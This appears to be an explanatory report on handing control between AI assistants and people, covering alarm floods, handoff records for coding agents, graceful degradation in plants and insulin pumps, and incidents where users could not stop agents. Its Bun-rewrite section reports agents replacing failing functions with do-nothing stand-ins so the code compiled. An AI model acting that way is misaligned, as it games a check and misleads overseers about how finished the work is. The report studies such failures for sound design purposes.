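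None of these remedies reliably exposes a wrong answer. For a high-stakes diagnosis, the most defensible combination is to have the doctor answer first, keep the assistant's analysis independent, and show the exact passage behind its advice. If the assistant abstains, it should tell the doctor that the condition still needs assessing.

### Alarm floods

Clinicians in these trials considered one case at a time, but warnings in a control room can arrive faster than anyone can read them. The equipment is connected, so one fault can set off many alarms. When a feed pump stops, for example, the flow drops, a tank runs low and a reactor overheats, and each problem triggers its own alarm. Every alarm may be correct, but the operator can't easily tell which one points to the cause. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced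 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Even a much slower flood of alarms can use up the time available. Suppose an alarm arrives every 20 seconds and takes a minute to deal with. After ten minutes, 30 alarms have arrived and the operator has dealt with ten. An operator who takes them in order will reach the newest one about 20 minutes later, which is how long the reactor in the earlier example takes to become dangerous. In practice, operators skip alarms or silence them in batches, and may dismiss the important one.

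The industry standard ISA-18.2 and the guide EEMUA 191 treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and under ISA-18.2 a plant should spend less than about 1% of its time in that state. Because these targets cover weeks of operation, a plant can meet them and still overwhelm its operators in an emergency. Engineers can also program the system to suppress alarms that follow from a known fault. But if it suppresses the wrong alarm, the operator may take the silence as reassurance, as the breast-screening readers apparently did.

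During a flood, an operator would most want an assistant's advice and have the least time to check it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, clear automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI assistant with 47 students in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. All the students had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. About half also had a suggestion box, which named the likely cause of a fault (sometimes before any alarm sounded), gave a shortened procedure and often recommended an exact controller setting. The students faced a pressure-control failure in the methanol tank, a failed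 nitrogen supply, and a temperature-control fault that led to a flood of alarms.

Students with the assistant reacted sooner, recovered faster, followed the procedures more accurately and had fewer alarms than students without it. But the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups, and in the flood, students with the assistant found it hard to recover the plant or follow the recommended settings precisely. Two other results are unusable as they stand because the paper is inconsistent about them. Situation awareness is higher with the assistant in the abstract but lower in the detailed results, and overall performance is better without the assistant in the results but better with it in the discussion.

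In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, plant equipment failed but the assistant never did. They considered its suggested settings "ideally optimal" and used the gap between those settings and a student's own as a measure of the student's error, so a student who rightly rejected a suggestion would have scored worse. The experiment supports using such an assistant when it works, but it can't show whether operators would notice bad advice. Eye tracking gives some reason to worry, because students with the assistant looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures they would have needed to check those suggestions.

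The assistant had one safeguard that didn't depend on the operator. One model calculated the exact setting and another calculated a safe range. If the setting fell outside the range, the screen showed only the range. This should stop some bad advice from reaching the operator, unless both models make the same mistake.

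## What should be handed over at the moment of takeover?

Someone who steps in after a failure inherits half-finished work. Suppose an AI agent stops partway through speeding up a shop's product page. The programmer can open the files it changed, but can't tell from them whether the latest change worked, which other methods the agent tried and abandoned, or why it altered settings that other programs share. Without that history, the programmer may repeat a failed attempt or undo a correct change.

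A handoff record is an account of the work done, the evidence and the open doubts, for whoever takes over. Unlike the running display described earlier, it has to make sense to someone who wasn't watching.

### The cost of missing history

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures how much extra work a coding agent has to do when it takes over from another agent and history is missing. Every successor in the experiment was an AI model, so the results apply to people only indirectly.

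The researchers started with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check each repair. The benchmark's time estimates for these tasks range from 15 minutes to four hours. An agent built on the AI model Qwen began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the last point, so there were 181 interruptions in all.

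At each interruption, the researchers froze the files and gave them to a new agent along with the original task. Some new agents got nothing else. Others also got the first agent's raw log, a free-form summary of it, or structured notes with fixed fields. They tested all four versions with three models, for 2,172 runs in total. The table shows the median number of steps, counting each action and each tool result as a step, and the share of tasks solved.

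| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
| Files and raw log | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Files and summary | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Successors with some kind of history needed 20% to 59% fewer steps than those with only the files, and read 42% to 63% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. The raw log saved the most steps, even though it made the opening instructions about 12 times as long. Successors with only the files had less to read at first but then did far more work inspecting files and rerunning tests. The savings from having a history don't count the work of writing the notes. They persisted when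 the researchers repeated 40 of the interruptions three times each, and again when Gemma and Devstral took turns as the first agent.

The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The raw log raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, a statistically significant gain for all three models. Summaries and structured notes produced a significant gain only for Devstral.

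History mattered more when the interruption followed a failed test. Successors with only the files needed the most steps there, and the raw log raised the share of tasks solved by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. This makes sense because the files alone don't show that a test failed or that the newest change was a response to it. But there were only 31 such interruptions, so those gains amount to four and six extra tasks, and Gemma solved two fewer tasks with a summary than with the files alone.

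Summaries helped partly because they made the successor less likely to break repairs that already worked. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the first agent's repair already passed the benchmark's tests. As the successor, Devstral broke 14 of these repairs when it had only the files, and one when it had a summary. This difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 extra tasks that Devstral solved with a summary.

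At another 110 interruptions, the task was unfinished. Successors with only the files completed 14% to 24% of these tasks, and those who also had the best kind of record completed 24% to 28%. So a record can save successors a lot of rediscovery without making a hard bug much easier to fix.

Structured notes with fixed fields had no clear advantage over free text. In one task, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about its partial repair. In another, the successors with the log or the summary succeeded, while the one with structured notes failed, apparently because its notes didn't make clear whether the tests had passed. Some compact notes omitted an exact test command or a warning. Some successors also trusted the first agent's mistaken interpretation despite instructions to check it.

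### When the successor is a person

People can't read a log as quickly as these models did. The typical raw log added about 80,000 characters, or roughly 13,000 words, to the successor's instructions. Reading that much prose at 240 words a minute would take 55 minutes, and logs are slower to read. The summaries and structured notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, which take about two minutes to read. A person would probably do best to read the notes and keep the log to search if they doubt a line in the notes.

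The experiment can't show whether the savings would be larger or smaller for people than for models. A programmer who knows the shop's code needs less explanation than a new agent does, but takes much longer to reread files.

People may also trust a record too much. The physicians described earlier often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one, and a line such as "the bug is in the price lookup" could mislead a reader in a similar way. In the structured notes from KC and Budathoki's experiment, software filled in the changed files and the latest test result, while a model wrote the explanation of the problem and the recommended next step. Labeling these sources in the record would be a partial remedy, because the reader would know which lines need checking.

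The deadline also limits how long a record can be. A programmer can usually spare two minutes to read one, but the operator of the overheating reactor in the earlier example has 20 minutes for everything. A useful record for that operator might be a single line: "Cooling valve stuck at 30% since 10:04, controller requesting 80%, backup cooling ready."

### Taking over code that AI helped to write

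Programmers often take over finished code from someone they can't ask about it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such code is harder to extend if an AI assistant helped write it. In the first phase, 76 developers added a feature to a small web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. Seventy-five of the new developers finished. Nearly all the participants in the study were professionals.

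The new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. An automatic score for how easy code is to maintain averaged 8.49 out of 10 for the AI-assisted group and 8.44 for the other. Test coverage was the same in both groups, and the developers felt about equally productive.

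This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a real difference. Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution, and many of the others had to estimate their working time because they had taken breaks. The trial also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Most of the AI users in the first phase worked with tools that completed code or answered questions, so they probably understood much of what they submitted. Someone who takes over from an agent today may be the first person to read the code.

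The amount of code is more likely to cause trouble. Four of the AI-assisted developers added more than 2,000 lines each, and one of them added 10,788, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The two who added the most also had the highest maintainability scores, so their code was tidy despite its size. Borg and colleagues warn that careless use of AI could bloat codebases and leave developers with only a shallow understanding of them.

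#### A million lines in 11 days

The 2026 rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, was far larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude agents to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the rewrite added about a million lines. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reader would need more than four hours to read one minute of that output, and about 83 working weeks to read a million lines.

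Nobody could hand over that much code by explaining it afterwards, but several of Sumner's choices should make it easier to take over. The agents kept the old version's design and translated it file by file, so engineers who knew the Zig code can find their way around the Rust code. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to convert common patterns, and Claude saved the result as a guide. Bun's existing tests also worked on both versions. A new program written at that speed would have no older version that its team already knew, so the team would depend much more on a written record of the design.

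The rewrite also shows that the state of the files can be misleading. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, the agents replaced some of the failing functions with stand-ins that did no real work. Someone who took over then and saw only that the code compiled would have thought it was much closer to finished than it was.

Sumner deliberately showed the reviewing agents only the changed code, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. This is compatible with the results of the handoff experiment, because a reviewer may judge code better without its author's justification, while someone continuing the work needs to know what the author tried. A programmer taking over from an agent has to both find mistakes and continue the work, and could look at the changes first and read the agent's explanation afterwards.

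By July, Anthropic appeared to be using the Rust version inside Claude Code. The programmer Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names in the installed program. Widespread use is good evidence that the Rust version works, but it doesn't show how quickly an engineer could find a fault in it.

### Choosing when to take over

A record is of little use if the person has to take control before they can read it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied the moment of transfer in an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In a simple simulation, twenty-four Army aviators had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at the same time. An assistant could take over a job when a model estimated that they had too much to do, and return it when they had too little. In half of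 the sessions the aviators decided whether to accept each switch, and in the other half the switches were automatic. Half of the sessions also had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching.

The researchers paused the simulation to ask the aviators what was going on. Scores for understanding averaged about 0.84 out of 1 when the aviators controlled the switches and 0.64 when they didn't. One question was about which jobs the assistant had done in the previous round, which is easier to answer for someone who had approved each change, but that knowledge is still useful in a takeover. On questions about immediate details, such as which lights were on, the aviators did slightly worse when they controlled the switches.

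Vogl and colleagues also advise hiding the panel during demanding flying, because they conclude that it raised workload and reduced awareness. Most of their averages suggest the opposite. With the panel, the aviators were better at multitasking and at responding to the warning lights, and they scored 0.63 on questions about what would happen next, compared with 0.29 without it. Their understanding was somewhat lower with the panel, and they rated their workload about the same. The researchers had reversed the sign of several performance scores before the analysis, which may explain part of the contradiction.

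Workload, not a breakdown, triggered the transfers in this study, and the aviators received no handoff record. The results support letting people choose when to take a job back, if the situation allows it. A stuck coding agent can usually leave its work as it is until the programmer is ready, but an autopilot that has run out of control authority can't wait.

### How shift workers and doctors hand over

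Shift workers have long had to hand unfinished work to each other. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift knew that the pump was out of service, but not that its valve was missing. When the other pump failed, they started this one. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The public inquiry criticised the shift handover, in which no one had mentioned the valve.

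The British safety regulator now advises plants to hold handovers face to face, with written notes, and to take more care when equipment is under maintenance or the plant is in an unusual state. Talking lets the incoming operator ask about something the notes leave out.

Hospitals have gone further in standardising the content. Many use SBAR, a short format that covers the situation, its background, the speaker's assessment and a recommendation. The best-known test of a structured format is the I-PASS study, which Amy Starmer and colleagues published in 2014. Doctors in training at nine children's hospitals learned to hand over each patient in five parts:

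- how ill the patient is
- a summary of the case
- a list of things to do
- what might go wrong, and how to respond
- a repetition of the main points by the doctor who is taking over

Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and handovers took about as long as before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group. The hospitals also introduced training and observed the doctors' handovers, so the format may account for only part of the drop. This is consistent with the coding experiment, in which fixed fields did no better overall than free text.

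The coding notes had fields for remaining doubts and for undoing changes, but no plan for what might go wrong next, and the successor never repeated anything back. A programmer could copy the repetition step by describing the remaining problem in a sentence and asking the agent to correct it. That only works while the agent is still running. If it has crashed, the programmer depends on whatever the software saved, so the software has to store the log somewhere the crash can't affect. Another model can then write notes from the log.

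### A record for an agent that stopped halfway

Suppose the shop's agent reaches its spending limit during step 3, in which it stores prices for reuse instead of looking them up each time. Shortly before, it switched the disabled test back on, and the test failed. Its handoff record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Stopped at 14:32 at the spending limit. Step 3 of 5 unfinished. Customers still see the old page. | Software |
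| Goal | Load the product page in under 1 second, with correct prices | Programmer's request |
| Last test | "Run all tests": 212 passed, 1 failed. After a price change, the page showed 10.00 instead of 12.00. | Software |
| Files changed | product_page.py, price_lookup.py, shared_settings.py (storage time raised from 1 minute to 24 hours) | Software |
| Finished | Smaller images cut loading from 2.6 to 1.9 seconds. All tests passed afterwards. Keep this change. | Agent, with a link to the test results |
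| Tried and dropped | Requesting all prices together: 1.4 seconds, still too slow | Agent, with a link to the measurement |
| Not known | How often prices change. Assumed once a day, with no evidence. | Agent |
| Could go wrong | Other programs use the same storage time and may show old data. Not checked. | Agent |
| Next step | Ask how often prices change, shorten the storage time, and run the failed test again | Agent's suggestion |
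| Way back | Checkpoint saved after the images were finished | Software |

The status comes first because the programmer needs to know whether anything is urgent. Here customers still see the old page, so the programmer has time to read the rest. The goal is in the programmer's own words because the agent may have misunderstood it.

The test entry includes the command and the wrong price, so the programmer can reproduce the failure without searching for it. Some notes in the handoff experiment lacked this kind of detail. The list of files shows the old and new values of the shared setting, because the file name alone wouldn't show that the agent had made the storage time 1,440 times as long.

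The entry for finished work lists what the programmer should leave alone and links to the evidence. Devstral's record of breaking finished repairs suggests this entry is worth including. The entry for the abandoned attempt includes its result because the reason for dropping it may stop applying. If the shop decides 1.5 seconds is fast enough, the programmer can solve the problem by requesting the prices together, without storing them.

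The line about what the agent doesn't know may save the most time, because anyone who knows about the shop's hourly price changes can supply the answer at once. The warning about other programs covers a danger like that of the missing valve on Piper Alpha, because the next person may use the equipment without knowing about the change. The programmer should check those programs before using the new setting.

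The suggested next step is labelled and comes after the evidence, so that the programmer can form a view before reading the agent's. If there is no time to finish, the programmer can return to the checkpoint, an earlier saved state in which the page loads in 1.9 seconds and shows the right prices.

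## Should a failing assistant step down gradually or fail obviously?

The shop's agent stopped when it reached its spending limit. Its designer could have made it switch to a cheaper model instead, or stop editing files but keep answering questions about them. Engineers call this graceful degradation, where a system loses function in steps and keeps the safest part working.

Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a slow decline, known as graceful degradation, is hard for the person monitoring them to detect. The lists that engineers used in the 1980s to divide work between people and machines counted graceful degradation as a human strength, but she thought designers shouldn't copy it in computers.

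Yet the same paper contains a good argument for stepping down gradually. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it while the crew works out what is wrong. Bainbridge suggested that people could "buy time" with manual responses they had practised until they were automatic. An assistant that keeps part of its function can also give them time, but it is difficult to do this without hiding the failure.

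### Two separate choices

What an assistant keeps doing after a fault and what it tells people about the fault are separate design choices, which gives four combinations:

| After a fault | Clear announcement | Little or no announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the function continues | An insulin pump loses its glucose sensor, switches to a steady dose and sounds an alert | An AI service answers with a weaker model under the same name |
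| The function stops | An autopilot disconnects with a warning sound | Automatic steering cuts out silently, as in the driving study described earlier |

Bainbridge's objection applies to the upper right cell. It has much less force against an assistant that steps down and announces it.

A weak announcement can be almost as bad as none. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. It beeped briefly and showed two small abbreviations on its screen. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates, and about 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. If the receiver had gone blank, the officers would have turned to another instrument.

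### Stepping down in a process plant

Large refineries and chemical plants often have several layers of automatic control. At the top, an optimiser calculates the most profitable way to run the plant, perhaps once an hour. Below it, a coordinating controller adjusts dozens of targets together every minute or so, so that raising one temperature doesn't push a pressure past its limit. At the bottom, single feedback controllers like the one on the leaking tank each move one valve.

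Each layer sends targets to the one below. If the targets stop arriving, the lower layer can keep using the last ones it received, so the plant can keep running without its most sophisticated control.

| Layer that fails | What still works | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Coordination and single controllers | Little at first, though the plant slowly becomes less profitable |
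| Coordinating controller | Single controllers, at their last targets | Change targets and watch the limits that several controllers share |
| A single controller | The valve, in its last position | Adjust that valve by hand |

The last targets are not always safe. The most profitable operating point is often close to a limit, and after the coordinating controller fails, nothing automatic keeps the plant within that limit. A cautious design therefore moves the targets away from the limit as the system steps down.

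The operator also has to be able to do the manual work that each step down creates. Suppose a valve in manual needs half a minute of attention every five minutes. One operator can look after ten such valves and do nothing else. If a shared sensor fails and 30 controllers drop to manual together, one operator can't keep up, even though the system was designed to step down gradually.

*Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a similar design for medical systems by Kim and colleagues, in which a central computer sends each bedside device a list of modes instead of a single command. If the next message doesn't arrive, the device moves to the next mode on its list, and the last mode is a fail-safe. The device can step down on its own because the computer prepared the list while the connection still worked.

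### Switching without a jolt

A change between manual and automatic control can itself disturb a plant. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which makes the new controller start from the valve's present position. In the controller formula given earlier, the gain is the constant *a* that multiplies the current error, and the integral term is the other two terms added together. While the operator has manual control, the computer keeps resetting the integral term:

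integral term = manual output − gain × error

Suppose the operator has the valve 70% open, the gain is 3 and the error is 2. The integral term is 70 − 3 × 2 = 64. When the operator switches to automatic, the controller calculates 3 × 2 + 64 = 70, so the valve doesn't move. If the integral term had stayed at an old value of 50, the output would have been 56 and the valve would have suddenly closed by 14 percentage points. Switching from automatic to manual is simpler, because the manual setting can start at the last automatic setting.

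The method preserves whatever position it finds, including an extreme one. In the leaking tank described earlier, the valve is 95% open at minute 45, and the level still looks normal. Suppose the controller fails at that moment and hands over to the operator. If nobody acts, three designs give these results:

| At the handover | Low-level alarm | Tank empty |
|---|---|---|
| The valve returns to its usual 50% | After about 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
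| The valve stays at 95%, with no message | After 10 minutes | After 32 minutes |
| The valve stays at 95%, with the message "95% open, normally 50%" | After 10 minutes, but the operator already knows | After 32 minutes |

The jolt in the first design is an obvious failure, but the operator loses 22 minutes to it. In the second design, the operator takes over a tank that looks healthy, but its valve can open only five more percentage points, enough to match five more minutes of the leak's growth. A one-line message gives the operator the early warning of the first design and all the time that the second provides.

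### Fallback modes in medical devices

Medical device regulators expect manufacturers to plan both the reduced function and the message. The US FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance on equipment that measures something in a patient and adjusts treatment automatically, such as a pump that changes a drug dose as blood pressure changes. It recommends giving such equipment a fallback mode to enter when it detects a fault.

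In one of the guidance's examples, a sensor comes loose while a device is delivering a drug. The device can continue at a predetermined rate while it notifies the user. It should show why it changed mode, how much drug it gave in automatic mode, the history of the patient's vital signs, and how to fix the problem. The fallback mode should not hinder the user from taking over. FDA also asks manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time and training, and to verify that users can do what the fallback mode requires.

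When the device returns to automatic, it has to account for any treatment the user gave in the meantime. Suppose a pump may give at most 20 mg of a drug in an hour. It gives 5 mg, the sensor fails, and a nurse gives 12 mg by hand. If the sensor comes back within the hour and the pump counts only its own doses, it will allow another 15 mg when only 3 mg is safe under the limit. FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter what they delivered. Resetting the integral term serves the same purpose, but in that case the computer can read the number it needs from the valve.

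The FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, for the details of fallback modes. As last amended in 2020, the standard also covers controllers built on neural networks. The amendment requires a device to show and log its target, its output and the patient's measured response. *Closed-loop systems*, a guide from the Johner Institute, a consultancy, says the standard requires an alarm wherever a fallback is necessary.

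### When an insulin pump loses its sensor

Automated insulin pumps show how differently companies handle the same fault. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every few minutes the pump adjusts the background dose of insulin. When the readings stop, the pump no longer knows whether more insulin would help or harm. A July 2026 comparison by ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, describes what each system does next:

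| System | When sensor readings stop | If they don't come back | Return to automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Steady dose chosen by the algorithm | Manual mode, unless the user enters a blood glucose reading in time | After the user enters a reading |
| Omnipod 5 | Steady dose chosen by the algorithm, after 20 minutes | The steady dose continues | Automatic |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Manual mode, after 20 minutes | Manual mode continues | Automatic |
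| twiist | Manual mode, within 30 minutes | Manual mode continues | Automatic |
| iLet | Automatic doses based on blood glucose readings that the user enters | The pump stops delivering insulin after 72 hours | When the sensor reconnects |

In manual mode, the pump delivers background rates that someone programmed earlier. These may be out of date if the person's needs have changed, whereas the algorithm's rates reflect recent use. But a person who programmed the rates at least knows what the pump will do.

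The iLet keeps the most function at first but then loses all of it, because it has no programmed rates and therefore no manual mode to fall back on. Its users need to carry a meter at all times and have a separate plan for insulin in case the sensor is out for more than three days. The pump displays its recent daily doses, a small handoff record that can help users work out injections, but only if they still know how to inject.

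The announcements vary too. On the older MiniMed 770G pump, the steady dose lasts up to 90 minutes before the pump switches to manual. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes the sign on the screen, a shield that turns grey with a white outline. Someone who is asleep, or has the pump in a pocket, won't see that. The technical guide for the newer MiniMed 780G lists a lost sensor signal among the alerts that may become a siren if the user doesn't clear them within ten minutes. A siren is annoying when the fault is trivial, but people can notice it without looking at the screen.

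Returning to automatic mode can take much longer than leaving it. *Medtronic's Returning to SmartGuard Auto Mode* lists seven conditions for doing so on the 770G, including good sensor readings and a new blood glucose reading. After an alarm that resets the pump, the user must turn automatic mode on again and wait through a five-hour warm-up, according to *Medtronic's Exiting SmartGuard™ Auto Mode*. An unnecessary step down can therefore leave the user without automatic mode for a long time.

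Users seem to lose patience with automation that often hands back control. In 2020, Cari Berget and colleagues reported on 92 young people who had started using the 670G, an earlier pump in the same series. The young people's time in automatic mode fell from about 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth, and about 30% of them stopped using automatic mode. In a 2021 trial with 113 adolescents and young adults, participants spent about 86% of their time in automatic mode with a newer algorithm and 75% with the 670G's. These percentages don't distinguish between times when the pump forced an exit and times when people chose manual control.

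### When an obvious handover fails

Air France 447 is the best-known case against relying on an obvious failure alone. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the aircraft's systems worked as designed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the speed data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The pilots noticed immediately, and within seconds one of them said that they had lost the speed readings.

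The pilot flying moved the controls rapidly from side to side, almost as far as they would go, and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed these excessive movements to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

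So the crew knew that the automation had failed, but not what the failure meant. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit didn't display this clearly. The stall warning was also designed to stop whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it relied on as invalid. The warning could therefore stop while the aircraft was still deep in the stall.

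The wrong speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The engines and the instruments that show whether the nose is up or down still worked. The correct response was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the crew had sorted out the readings. An automatic fallback that did this for two minutes, with a message such as "speed readings disagree, holding pitch and power", would have outlasted the fault, but we can only guess whether it would have saved the flight. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions without crashing, so an abrupt handover doesn't always end badly, but the outcome depends heavily on what the crew does in the first ten seconds.

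Another way to soften a handover is to avoid a single moment of transfer. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether a car and its driver should take turns steering or steer together, with the car applying gentle forces to the wheel that the driver can feel and resist. The case for steering together is that the driver is already involved when the automation reaches its limits. They disagreed about this, partly because shared steering brings only small gains over driving by hand. They compromised on sharing control in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns in simple ones.

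### Unannounced changes in AI services

AI services can lose quality without any sign on the screen. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switch to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. Soon after the launch, the switch broke for part of a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI also added a menu that let users choose the fast or the slower mode.

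The next month, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving some sensitive conversations from the model they had picked to another. OpenAI said it was testing a safety measure and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. There may be good reasons to switch models, but naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a change.

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated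 mistakes. Those recoveries are another example of hidden compensation. The company responded with more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the systems customers use.

In April 2026 Anthropic traced another round of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. The company had deliberately lowered the default level of reasoning, which made the agent respond faster, and it reversed this after about a month. Another change was a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning during a session and made it forgetful. Anthropic said it would test changes more widely, release them more gradually and have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

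Users would notice a complete outage at the first request, but they struggle to detect such a decline because it resembles chance variation. Suppose a coding agent normally completes 80% of its tasks and a fault lowers this to 70%. A programmer who gives it 20 tasks a day will see about 14 successes instead of 16. But the daily number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a day with 14 successes is unremarkable. The programmer would need about 144 tasks, or a week's work, before the shortfall reached three standard deviations.

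The provider can notice the fault much more easily. If it runs 1,000 test tasks, the same fault produces 100 fewer successes, a drop of about eight standard deviations. A provider that switches models on purpose already knows about the switch, so it doesn't need statistics and can put the model's name beside the answer.

### Order, announcement and timing

An assistant that steps down should first give up the functions that do the most damage when they go wrong, and retain those that keep the situation stable. A coding agent should lose the ability to make changes before it loses the ability to explain them. If the main model becomes unavailable, a smaller one could propose changes for approval, or only answer questions about the code. Closed-loop drug systems have a similar intermediate step. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*,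 a review of automatic blood-pressure treatment, describes designs in which the computer suggests a dose and a clinician confirms it. This works only if the suggestions are still good, so it suits a broken pump connection better than a faulty blood-pressure sensor.

If an assistant steps down gradually, two or three steps are probably enough. People sometimes act as if a system were in one mode when it is in another. De Winter and colleagues note that these mode errors are more likely when a system has many modes and changes between them by itself. Every extra step adds a mode that the user may not recognise.

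How quickly an assistant should step down depends on the fault. *PQ-Neurolink*, a 2026 design for connecting brain signals to devices such as robotic arms, enters its safe state immediately if a message fails a security check. A late message may be an ordinary wireless glitch, so the system waits for three missed or outdated updates in a row, which takes 60 to 120 milliseconds. An insulin pump can wait 20 minutes for a missing reading, because glucose changes slowly. But a wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one, because the assistant will act on it.

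The announcement should come at the moment of the change and stay visible for as long as the reduced mode lasts. For the shop's agent, it might read:

```
Main model unavailable since 14:32. A smaller model is running.
It can explain code but not change it.
Step 3 is paused. The live page has not changed.
To do: wait, or continue by hand from the handoff record.
```

If nobody responds, the message should become harder to ignore, as on the 780G. It should also include any value that is far from normal, such as a valve at 95%, because a smooth transfer removes the jolt that would have drawn attention to the value.

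The reduced mode also has to last long enough for a person to notice, understand and act. Suppose a pump holds a steady dose for 90 minutes and sounds a siren after ten. A sleeper who needs five minutes to wake up and 15 to find a meter and test their blood has an hour to spare. If the pump only shows a grey shield on its screen, the person may sleep through all 90 minutes. If no fallback can last long enough, the designer can't rely on the person to take over in time, however clear the alert is.

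An assistant should be more cautious about stepping back up than about stepping down. A sensor that works for a minute and fails again could make the assistant switch back and forth between modes, so the assistant should wait until the sensor has proved stable. It can then step back up automatically if nobody has changed anything in the meantime. If the programmer edited the code while the agent was limited to answering questions, the agent should read those edits and ask about any it can't explain before it writes more code.

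## Can the person stop the assistant and undo what it did?

An assistant hands over control only if something detects a fault. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task may detect nothing wrong and carry on, so the person needs controls that don't depend on the agent's judgement. These controls can limit what the agent can do, stop it while it acts, or reverse the effects afterwards.

### What goes wrong in reported incidents

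Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied how people lose control of AI systems. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and checked 950 candidates against the press reports behind them. They kept 695 in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people. They define agents broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants as well as programs that work alone.

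The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also recorded whether a person took part in each of the system's contributions (low autonomy) or the system worked by itself between contacts (high autonomy). Four of the 12 kinds concern stopping, limiting or undoing:

| Failure | What it means | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
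|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action or get it corrected | 42 | 22 | 20 |

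Wang and colleagues warn that these counts cover only documented incidents and don't measure how often agents fail. Companies rarely publicise failures that they catch internally, and severe cases attract more press. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from recent years, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing newer systems with older ones. One would still expect the 54 to 6 split, because an agent that takes many steps between check-ins with a person can complete a harmful one before anyone looks.

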